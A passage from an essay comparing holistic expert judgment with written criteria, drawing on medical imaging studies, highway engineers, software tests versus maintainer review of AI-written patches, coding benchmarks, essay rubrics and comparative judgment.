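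Checklists can also be graded, as in a Danish test of heart ultrasound. Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, had 45 doctors scan the same healthy man. An expert rated the recorded images with one overall mark from 1 to 5 and with a checklist that gave up to 5 points for each of many features, 440 points in total. Both methods separated interns, residents and consultants about equally well; the overall mark had a correlation of 0.76 with level of expertise, and the checklist 0.74. But a second expert, who rated ten of the scans, agreed far more closely with the first on the checklist (0.95) than on the overall mark (0.61).

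When the researchers used the average checklist score instead of the total, agreement fell to 0.66. Dividing every total by the same number wouldn't change the agreement, so they may have averaged only the images that each doctor had recorded. In that case, most of the checklist's advantage came from counting missing images. Two experts can easily agree that an image is missing, but they may find it as hard to agree on the quality of one image as on that of the whole scan.

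### Telling ovarian tumors from harmless cysts

An ultrasound scan can help show whether a mass on or near an ovary is cancer. Experienced examiners often recognize the type of mass from its overall appearance. The International Ovarian Tumor Analysis (IOTA) group has tried to turn this skill into explicit criteria. Its Simple Rules list five features that suggest cancer and five that suggest a harmless mass. If a mass has features from only one list, the rules classify it accordingly. If it has features from both lists or neither, the result is inconclusive, which happens in about 15% to 24% of cases.

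IOTA's ADNEX model instead uses a formula to calculate a percentage risk for every patient from nine facts, including age, a blood test result and the size of the solid part of the mass.

**Sensitivity** is the share of cancers that a method detects, and **specificity** is the share of harmless masses that it correctly identifies. *Validation of the Performance of International Ovarian Tumor Analysis (IOTA) Methods* covered 230 women with early ovarian cancer and 1,423 with a harmless mass, all scanned by experienced examiners before surgery. The Simple Rules, with inconclusive results counted as cancer, had a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 73.4%. The examiners' own impressions had a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 86.7%.

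So the rules found about 10 more cancers but raised about 190 more false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how harmful it is to miss an early cancer compared with sending a healthy woman for a bigger operation than she needs. Much of the difference also comes from a decision, separate from the rules, to treat "don't know" as "cancer".

A smaller study, *Comparison of Ultrasound Scores in Differentiating between Benign and Malignant Adnexal Masses* (2023), used several methods on the same 122 women. This time the Simple Rules missed more cancers than the examiner did but raised fewer false alarms.

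| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's impression | 87.8% | 69.1% |
| Simple Rules | 66.7% | 89.2% |
| ADNEX with the blood test | 95.1% | 74.1% |
| ADNEX without the blood test | 87.8% | 67.9% |

ADNEX did better than the examiner on both measures, but only 41 of the women had cancer, so its higher sensitivity means it detected just three more cases. Without the blood test, it did no better than the examiner. The advantage may therefore have come from the extra information rather than the formula.

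Criteria could be more valuable where no expert is available. Chankrachang, Lattiwongsakorn and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Performance of ADNEX Model and IOTA Simple Rules*, studied 342 masses that residents in Thailand had scanned after a 20-hour course. With the residents' observations as input, ADNEX reached a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 81.0%, not far from the figures for expert impressions in the large study. But the two studies had different patients, and experienced staff supervised the residents. The researchers didn't record the residents' own overall impressions, so we don't know how much the model improved on them. Still, the study shows that people with limited experience can record features well enough for a formula to use.

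Doctors can also combine the two approaches by using criteria for the clear cases and an expert for the rest. The *ESGO/ISUOG/IOTA/ESGE Consensus Statement on preoperative diagnosis of ovarian tumours* (2021) cites a meta-analysis which found that applying the Simple Rules first and asking an expert only about the inconclusive masses was as accurate as having expert examiners assess everyone. The rules settle around four fifths of cases, so the experts would have far fewer scans to read.

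### Scoring prostate scans

Radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI scans can rate their overall suspicion from 1 to 5, which is known as a Likert score. Or they can use PI-RADS (the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System), which describes how an area should look to get each score on each type of image and has fixed rules for combining the scores.

Khoo, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Likert vs PI‐RADS v2*, had expert radiologists rate 489 scans using both an overall score and PI-RADS. About 84% of men would have been sent for a biopsy under the overall score and 85% under PI-RADS, but the overall score better predicted which men had significant cancer. This may be partly because radiologists could consider clinical information in the overall score, while PI-RADS uses only the images. Khoo and colleagues advise radiologists to use the overall score only once they have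 enough experience with these scans.

Other comparisons showed no such advantage. In *Audit of cancer yields after prostate MRI*, the two systems agreed on 87% of 323 scans and had the same cancer detection rates. In *Prostagram MRI in a screening population*, Mayor, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2023) tested a faster scan without contrast dye on men from the general population. The two systems were equally accurate, but the overall score led to more biopsies without detecting more significant cancers. A radiologist's sense of what looks suspicious may be less reliable in a group where fewer men have the disease, though the study didn't test this explanation.

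In *Comparison of interreader reproducibility of the prostate imaging reporting and data system*, Rosenkrantz, Lim and colleagues (2013) tested whether written criteria most help beginners, who have the least experience to draw on. Three radiologists with six, four and one years of experience used an early version of PI-RADS to score 18 regions of the prostate in each of 55 patients. The table shows how closely their scores matched, where 1 is perfect agreement.

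| Readers and area | PI-RADS | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Two experienced readers, transition zone | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Experienced and inexperienced, transition zone | 0.09–0.28 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Experienced and inexperienced, whole prostate | 0.34–0.48 | 0.47–0.50 |

The criteria didn't bring the beginner closer to the experienced readers, and in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate, they seem to have moved the beginner further away. With only one beginner, this could be peculiar to that person. But a related study of accuracy, *Prostate cancer localization using multiparametric MR imaging* (Rosenkrantz, Kim and colleagues, 2013), also found that radiologists did better with the overall score in the transition zone. Elsewhere the results were mixed. For more aggressive tumors, one of the three radiologists found more with PI-RADS (89% compared with 83%), and the other two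 did about equally well with both.

Newer versions of PI-RADS have clearer descriptions, but experience still matters. In *Characterization of high-grade prostate cancer at multiparametric MRI*, Di Franco, Souchon and colleagues (2023) gave 21 radiologists the same 240 suspicious areas to score. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen area without significant cancer. Guessing gives 0.5. Senior radiologists with at least five years' experience of these scans reached 0.80, while less experienced seniors and juniors both reached 0.74.

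On one type of image, 17 readers in the study put the same area in the category for a "linear, wedge-shaped or diffuse" dark area, two chose the category for an area without clear edges, and two chose the one for a distinct mass, even though all of them were following the same definitions. Readers still have to see for themselves whether a gray patch has an edge. The features of ovarian masses may be easier for beginners because several of them, such as the number of compartments or the width of the solid part, can be counted or measured.

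### Highway engineers and their own formulas

In the imaging studies, the experts used criteria that other people had written. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and three colleagues tested what happens when experts work out their own in *Direct Comparison of the Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition in Expert Judgment* (1987).

Twenty-one highway engineers judged the attractiveness, safety and traffic capacity of 40 rural roads. The researchers' benchmarks were ratings by members of the public for attractiveness, accident rates for safety, and a standard engineering calculation for capacity.

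The engineers also made each judgment in three ways. The researchers showed them film strips of the roads to encourage intuition, and bar graphs of features such as lane width and the number of curves to encourage a mixture of intuition and analysis. For the analytical method, each engineer had to write a formula for calculating the answer from these features. Every engineer did all nine combinations, so the researchers could compare each person's intuition with the same person's analysis. Earlier research had mostly compared people's intuition with a statistical formula fitted by somebody else.

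The engineers' intuitive and mixed judgments were often as accurate as their formulas, and frequently more accurate. The engineers tended to do best when the method suited the question, which meant intuition for attractiveness and analysis for capacity. This isn't entirely surprising, because attractiveness was measured by the public's overall impressions and capacity by a formula. Safety is the most informative of the three, because accidents happen regardless of how anyone judges the road.

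Analysis could give very precise answers, but it was more likely than intuition to produce extreme errors. An intuitive judge takes in many features at once, so a mistake about one usually shifts the verdict only a little. In a formula, misplacing a decimal point or multiplying instead of adding can make the answer badly wrong.

Which method looks better depends on how errors are measured. In an invented example, an engineer's intuition is off by 3 points on each of ten roads, while a formula is exactly right on nine and off by 10 on the last. The formula has the smaller average error (1 point compared with 3) but the larger average squared error (10 compared with 9), because squaring gives more weight to big mistakes. If one badly misjudged road could lead to deaths, intuition may be the safer choice. Better still, the engineer could use both, since a formula's worst errors are often the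 easiest for an experienced person to notice.

The result is consistent with Dawes's findings. His formulas only added up sensible features on comparable scales, so there were few ways to go badly wrong. Hammond's engineers had to invent the whole formula and had no accident records to test it against. A law partner who writes a new rubric for a memo is in much the same position, and might want to try it on a few familiar memos before trusting the totals.

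### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting intuition in their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*: the cues must be regular, and people must get enough feedback to learn them. The two largely agreed, although Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition and Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked well, such as fire commanders. The feedback has to be prompt and clear, but the cues needn't be certain. Poker, for example, involves a lot of luck, but the odds are stable enough for players to develop skill. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

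Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them.

These conditions help explain some of the imaging results. An examiner who assesses an ovarian mass before surgery can read the pathologist's report soon afterwards. Radiologists who read prostate scans get feedback mainly on men who go on to have a biopsy, and may never hear about a cancer they missed. Examiners in medical schools are probably worse off, since few find out how good a doctor each student became. They can learn to agree with other examiners without becoming more accurate.

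In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared experts across professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, chess masters and accountants tended to perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, stockbrokers and people who select staff tended to perform poorly. Shanteau thought the difference lay mostly in the tasks. Experts do better when they judge things rather than human behavior, when similar problems recur, and when they get feedback.

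Shanteau also included tasks that people can break down into parts. This makes it hard to reserve overall judgment for work that criteria can't describe, because people can often write down the regular cues that train an expert's intuition. The IOTA group did this for ovarian masses. Alongside the Simple Rules, it described a few typical appearances that allow an instant diagnosis in about 43% of cases. According to the consensus statement, these descriptions reflect the pattern recognition examiners already use.

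## Software tests, inspection checklists and the maintainer's verdict

Programmers can write some of their criteria, called tests, so exactly that a computer can apply them, whereas a person still has to apply doctors' written criteria for reading a scan. Each test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A collection of tests is called a test suite.

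For example, the developers of stdlib, a large JavaScript library, wanted a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, since a single emoji can consist of several characters. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reproduces the developers' 26 tests for it. One test cuts "hello" from position 0 to position 3 and passes if the result is "hel". Others use family emoji, a Hindi word and negative positions.

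These tests are almost perfectly reliable, since anyone who runs them on the same function should get the same results unless the computer's setup interferes. Their validity is less certain. A function may pass all 26 and still fail on an input that nobody thought of. Two functions that give the same answers also get the same score, even if one is clear and the other is very hard to follow. Nor can tests like these show whether code follows the project's conventions, is well documented or will be easy to change later.

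### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Someone who wants to change an open-source program sends a patch to its maintainers, who read it and decide whether to merge it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with this kind of review. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025, attempt 18 tasks from stdlib and one other project without seeing the tests. The model's code passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

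The researchers then checked 15 of the patches for five kinds of problem.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

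None of the 15 patches was ready to merge. METR's reviewers scored five criteria separately and required a patch to meet all of them, which amounts to a rubric, although METR calls the review "holistic". The patches did worse in review than in the tests because the reviewers' criteria covered more.

The strict rule also makes the patches look worse than they were. All four that passed the tests added too few new tests, which was enough by itself to rule them out. The researchers estimated, very roughly, that a person could get these four ready in an average of 26 minutes each, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on the tasks.

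Four patches are a small sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. METR (2026) therefore asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. The patches were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects that AI companies had widely used to compare their models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

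The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a maintainer's verdict is far from a perfect standard. Part of the reason may be that they had to work without their usual automatic checks. But they rated about 85% of the patches as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable, so they seem to have been more consistent in rating a patch's quality than in deciding whether to accept it.

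To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34% would become 50%. Even then, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

Half is still much better than the earlier comparison's result of none. But these tasks were far smaller, with human patches that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 before. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had ruled out all four of the earlier patches.

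Maintainers rejected some patches for their style. They rejected others because the patch didn't solve the problem or broke something else, errors that the tests had missed. Claude 4 Opus was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at passing the tests, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional patches that passed were poorly written. Anyone comparing the two models by test scores would have overestimated the improvement.

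The tests were better at ruling patches out. For 27 of the problems, maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they found only one problem where the tests had rejected acceptable work. For these patches, passing the tests was nearly necessary for merging but far from sufficient. The models might still have satisfied the maintainers if, like most human developers, they could have revised their patches after review, but they had a single attempt and no feedback. Newer models may also do better.

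### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified by paying engineers to remove problems whose tests were unfair. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the collection, partly because many unfair tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

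In 49 of these problems, the tests were too narrow because they accepted only one way of writing the solution. The tests for one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for things the description didn't mention. One description from SymPy, a mathematics library, covered a single bug, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

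The 82 problems make up about 16% of the collection, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. To do much better, a model would have to guess or remember details that appear only in the tests. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of some problems, which means that those problems were in the model's training data. One problem required GPT-5.2 to add an option that the description didn't clearly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled that the real project had introduced this option in a later version.

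The audit and the maintainers' study used different standards, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The engineers looked for tests that could reject working code, while the maintainers decided whether they would merge the code a model had written, and found almost no good work among the failed patches. A badly written patch that fixes the bug under a different function name would show that the tests are flawed, but a maintainer would still reject it. The maintainers' 27 problems also came from only three projects.

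OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were again too strict, and others were lenient enough to pass incomplete solutions. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing some of the broken ones.

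The developers wrote these tests to check one particular patch, often after a long discussion with its author, and had no reason to allow for every other acceptable solution. Benchmark makers then reused the tests to grade other people's work. Scriven's distinction between lists for doing a task and lists for grading it applies here, since a test suite can serve a project well and still grade that work unfairly.

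### Turning a maintainer's verdict into criteria

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to write criteria specifically for grading that cover qualities ordinary tests miss. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects created Cognition's benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. It is meant to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's patch. The maintainers spend more than 40 hours on each task, much of it writing and revising criteria. Computers and AI judges then apply those criteria, so no maintainer gives a verdict on each patch.

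Some criteria are "blockers", which a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, just as one missed killer item can make the rest of a pilot's checklist irrelevant. Otherwise, the score is a weighted sum of the criteria the patch meets.

Many criteria are still ordinary tests. If a solution uses a different function name or error message, a language model can adapt the tests to fit it, which avoids the problem with pylint. The grading software also runs the patch's own new tests on the original, faulty program. These should fail, because a test that passes before the repair can't detect the bug. Other criteria limit which files a patch may change or how many lines it may add. An AI judge follows written instructions to assess readability and design.

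In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a program. When a warning ran over several lines, the model used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would end up there. Under the task's criteria, this was a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

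This suggests that even ease of later change can sometimes become a criterion. But the maintainer has to think of the fault in advance or notice it in trial solutions. To find gaps, the task's writer also tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. They then write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out as they should.

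At 40 hours each, the original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, but Cognition can reuse the criteria. Lu and colleagues ran every model five times on each task at each level of reasoning effort, which produced 750 patches per model at each level. Maintainers could hardly review that many by hand whenever a new model came out.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps most of this method but has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. The table shows each model's score at its best level of reasoning effort.

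| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

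A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so these scores aren't the percentage of patches that a maintainer would merge.

The scores also depend heavily on the number of blockers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 95% chance of clearing each blocker, independently of the rest. It would clear every blocker in a set of seven about 70% of the time, and in a set of ten about 60% of the time, although its code is no worse. So the lower scores on the new version don't by themselves show how much harder the work is.

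Some of the new criteria cover requirements that the instructions don't state. For instance, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a good patch should fix both. A competent programmer could work out that requirement from the instructions and the existing code, unlike the one in the SymPy problem, where OpenAI faulted the tests for going beyond the description. This distinction is reasonable, but someone still has to judge which requirements are obvious enough.

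It is harder to say how well the criteria reproduce a maintainer's verdict. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives (bad solutions that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro, but SWE-Bench Pro has serious flaws. A stronger check would be to give maintainers a sample of the graded patches without the scores and ask which they would merge. The scores couldn't match their answers perfectly, since the maintainers in the 2026 study rejected some human patches that their projects had already merged.

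Criteria can also be stricter than the verdicts they are based on. In 80% of the tasks in the new version, Cognition uses a model solution that differs from the patch the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found subtle errors in the merged patches, and in one case an AI agent found a security hole. People who spend days working out what a good solution requires can notice problems they missed in an ordinary review.

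### Inspecting documents that no computer can run

Software teams also inspect work they can't test, such as a requirements document, which is written before the program and describes what it must do. Several people read the document for faults, then usually meet to combine their findings. Many inspectors use a checklist based on mistakes from past projects.

In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested whether such a list helps. They had 48 computer science graduate students, in teams of three, inspect documents for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults) and for a system that monitors water levels (24 pages, 42 known faults). Nobody had planted these faults.

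Some teams had only a general description of the types of fault, such as missing functions and ambiguous or inconsistent information. Other teams also had a checklist of detailed questions about the same types, like "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" For the remaining teams, the researchers turned checklist items into step-by-step procedures called scenarios. Each member followed a different scenario to look for a particular class of fault, such as inconsistent data types.

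The teams with scenarios found a larger share of the faults than the others, and the teams with a checklist found about the same share as those reading without guidance. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and found the same pattern. Meetings produced no net gain in either experiment, because the teams found some new faults there but failed to report about as many that a member had already found alone.

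The scenarios covered only some of the checklist's items, so their advantage can't have come from being more complete. One likely reason is that a general question leaves the hardest part, finding the faults, to the reader. To say whether all the interfaces are clearly defined, the reader must first find any that aren't. A procedure could instead have the reader list every signal that passes between two parts of the system and look up where the document defines each one. A surgical team knows how to carry out each step on its checklist, but a reviewer may remember that interfaces matter and still not notice that one is missing.

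The other likely reason is that the scenarios divided up the work. In an invented example, three reviewers with the same checklist each find 30% of the faults. If chance alone decides which ones each of them finds, the team finds

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

of the faults. If they all notice the same obvious ones, the team finds only 30%. Now suppose each reviewer concentrates on a third of the faults, finds 60% of those and happens to notice 20% of the rest. For every fault there is one specialist and two other readers, so the team finds

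1 − 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.74

Specialists don't always find more faults than general readers, though. If the reviewers in this example noticed nothing outside their own third, the team would find only 60%, less than the 66% that three independent general readers would find. Specialization is also risky if nobody is responsible for some kind of fault.

Porter and colleagues changed the instructions and the division of labor together, so the experiments can't show which mattered more. The researchers never moved a team from scenarios to another method, because the team might have kept using what it had learned, and they couldn't rule out that some of the scenario teams were simply better. The documents were shorter than real ones and mostly in a formal notation that few companies used. The results may not apply to reviewing code, because a code reviewer can run the program and may already know which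 parts tend to go wrong.

Still, they suggest what a useful criterion for code quality might look like. "Is this code easy to maintain?" leaves nearly everything to the judge, whether human or AI. "Does every line of a warning go through LOG_WARNING?" is easy to answer, but only someone who knew the project would think to ask it, and the answer is useless for the next task. A computer can settle whether code works on the tested cases. FrontierCode suggests that people can write criteria for much of the rest, one task at a time, if they can spend a week on each. Nobody has shown that a general list could do the same for any patch. The last of the five criteria in the 2025 review was "other" code quality problems, so the reviewers still had to use their own judgment for whatever the list had missed.

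## Essays, creative work and legal work

FrontierCode's maintainers can write detailed criteria because every solution to a task has to make the program do the same thing. But two students can answer the same essay question with different arguments and evidence and both deserve the top grade, and lecturers usually write the rubric before seeing any answers.

### Sadler's case against preset criteria

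Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that a list of criteria written in advance can't fully capture the quality of essays, designs, performances and other work with no single right answer. Sadler excludes tasks whose criteria cover everything that matters, such as devising a procedure that only has to be correct, efficient and robust.

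Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria. Sadler collected more than 50 from published lists, and that collection still wasn't complete. Any one rubric therefore leaves out most of the things a reader might value, and some essays will be good or bad because of something it leaves out. These omissions are part of u in the earlier model of errors.

Sadler suggests testing a list of criteria by looking for an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and for a mediocre work that does. FrontierCode does something like the second test when it tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution. An outstanding work with one low score is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in how the scores are combined rather than in the list.

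Sadler thinks a longer list wouldn't solve the problem, because readers recognize some qualities they can't put into words and because the criteria affect one another. A plain style, for instance, might suit a tightly argued essay but make a thinly argued one look weaker. Six criteria have 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and an ordinary points rubric doesn't account for any of them. Zou and Xu (2026) make a similar argument about fiction in *Creative Quality Alignment*, where a character's psychology shapes the plot and the plot limits the tone. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, since they trained one small language model on about 100 examples and used no human ratings.

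Sadler also objects to adding up points. Like the memo about the wrong contract, an essay that hardly addresses the question can still earn points for presentation, which misleads the student. A reader may also find an essay so original that its untidy structure hardly matters, yet it still loses points for structure.

These problems are real, but they may not change the total much. In the ellipse experiment Dawes described, a simple sum came very close to the true values, even though those values depended on products. Sadler doubts that research on prediction formulas carries over to grading, because researchers can check a prediction against what happened but have nothing similar for a grade. That is true, but it also means nobody can show that a holistic grade is closer to the truth.

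Sadler does not claim that traditional holistic marking works well either. Markers get tired, become more lenient or severe, and let what they know about a student influence the grade. A mediocre essay may get a lower grade if the marker has just read several excellent ones.

### What markers do with a rubric

Sadler talked to academics about how they mark in practice. They rarely reread an essay for each criterion. They form an overall view while noticing particular strengths and faults, then fill in the rubric. If the total doesn't match the grade they think the essay deserves, they often change the criterion scores until it does. These conversations are evidence that this happens, but they don't establish how often.

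If markers commonly work backward from an overall grade, their holistic and analytic marks should be similar. Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) found that they were at one university, in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*. Over four years, two assessors independently marked each essay, using holistic grade descriptions for 212 essays and analytic ones for 62. Each assessor gave every essay they marked both a holistic and an analytic score, and these didn't differ significantly, whichever descriptions the assessors used and however experienced they were.

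This result is less surprising than it sounds because the same people gave both the overall mark and the separate scores. Someone who has just given an essay 65 overall is unlikely to give it separate scores that add up to 52. A stronger test would have different people give the overall mark and the separate scores.

Assessors' experience mattered more than the type of rubric. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade than less experienced ones. But the final grade isn't an independent measure of quality, and if experienced assessors had more influence over it, that would also bring it closer to their own judgments.

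Another comparison favored analytic rubrics. *A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics* covers 325 manuscripts from student research projects in medicine. The average gap between two markers' scores was 6.63 points with holistic rubrics and 3.46 with analytic ones. The share of manuscripts that needed an extra person to settle the mark fell from 18.7% to 6.8%, though the yearly figures make it less clear that the analytic rubrics caused these improvements.

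| Year | Rubric | Manuscripts | Average gap between markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Holistic | 31 | 8.04 |
| 2017 | Holistic | 30 | 6.21 |
| 2018 | Holistic | 30 | 5.60 |
| 2019 | Analytic | 23 | 5.04 |
| 2020 | Analytic | 31 | 3.45 |
| 2021 | Analytic | 180 | 3.26 |

The gap was already shrinking before the rubric changed, and that trend continued in the first year with the new rubric. Markers may just have been improving, although the larger drop in 2020 could be a delayed effect of the change.

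Such studies may disagree partly because "holistic" and "analytic" describe the form a marker fills in better than how the marker thinks. In *Assessing the assessors*, a study of dental essays, three examiners worked through notes or a mental checklist, while the others went by general impression. In *Raters' perceptions of rating scales criteria* (Heidari, Ghanbari and Abbasi, 2022), nine experienced raters thought aloud as they scored essays, and some referred to the separate components of the scale even when rating holistically.

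If good marking depends on experience, universities could try to pass that experience on. In Rutherford, Pritchard and colleagues' *Marking the markers*, six academics spent three days marking 25 bioscience essays together. They found this valuable as training but much too slow for routine marking.

### Criteria as a way to explain a grade

Accuracy is only one reason to use criteria. In 1920, the psychologist Cyril Burt proposed scoring school compositions by separate criteria, mainly to make markers more consistent. Universities now also publish criteria so that students know what to aim for, can see how their work was graded, and get advice on specific weaknesses.

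Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby defended rubrics largely on these grounds in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007), a review of 75 studies. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by sample work or training for the markers. Rubrics can also help students learn by making expectations explicit. But Jonsson and Svingby didn't think a rubric makes a judgment valid by itself, so their conclusions are compatible with Sadler's. HEQCO (2020), an Ontario agency that advises on higher education, draws partly on their review when it recommends analytic rubrics for finding individual students' strengths and weaknesses. It regards holistic rubrics as easier and cheaper for large-scale assessment.

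Sadler thinks even the feedback is less useful than it looks, because two markers often agree on the grade but give quite different scores on the criteria. One might tell a student to work on structure while the other tells the same student to work on evidence. Publishing the criteria also creates a problem when a marker notices a decisive quality that isn't on the list. The marker must either break a promise to the students by counting it or ignore it and give the essay a grade they believe is wrong.

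### Ranking essays by comparing them

In comparative judgment, assessors decide which of two pieces of work is better, without a list of criteria or a grading scale. In 1927 Thurstone proposed that people are better at telling which of two things is greater than at giving either a number. This helps with essays because a harsh marker and a lenient one can agree on which of two is better even if they would grade each differently.

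When researchers fit the Bradley–Terry model to these choices, they usually work with the logarithm of each essay's strength, θ. The chance of essay A beating essay B then depends only on the difference between the two:

P(A beats B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(A) − θ(B)))

If essays A and B are equal in quality, a judge has a 50% chance of picking A. The chance is 73% if A is ahead by 1 unit and 88% if A is ahead by 2. When one essay is far better, nearly everyone picks it, and the choice provides little new information. The assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt therefore developed adaptive comparative judgment, which he described in a 2012 paper. Software updates its estimates of the essays' quality as the judges work and gives them pairs that seem close.

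Sophie Verhavert and colleagues (2019) combined 49 assessments in *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* and found that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison involves two essays, so a set of 100 essays needs 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90.

The usual measure, called scale separation reliability, is

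(V − E) / V

where V is the variance of the estimated strengths and E is the average error variance of those estimates. If V is 4 and E is 0.4, the reliability is 0.90.

Adaptive pairing can inflate this figure. Suppose all the essays are equally good and some win their first comparisons by luck. The software then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, so it seldom makes the comparisons between lucky and unlucky essays that would show they are equal. The estimated strengths stay too far apart, and V is too large. Tom Bramley, an assessment researcher at Cambridge, showed with simulations in 2015 that adaptive pairing can make even judges who choose at random appear quite reliable. Random pairing avoids this problem, and so does checking whether two separate groups of judges produce the same ranking.

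### Fifty-one lawyers and three levels of quality

A ranking can be reliable and still reflect something irrelevant, such as length. Yang and colleagues tried to check for this in legal work by having Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate versions for each of their 30 tasks. The instructions specified how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance each version should show.

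The 51 lawyers who judged the work had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the rest came through the data company Snorkel AI. For each task, a lawyer saw one version at each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in pairs, but not both. Experts from the legal AI company Harvey had written a separate rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria.

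| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

(For rubrics, a single judgment here means one lawyer's scores for two versions, with ties counted as half right.)

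The difference in the correlations looks much larger than the difference between single judgments, mostly because of pooling. Each pair of levels was compared about 17 times on each task. If 17 lawyers each have a 66.9% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. Pooling thus turns a difference of 13 percentage points into one of 29. The actual results were similar. The pooled comparisons put 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order, compared with 57% for the average rubric scores.

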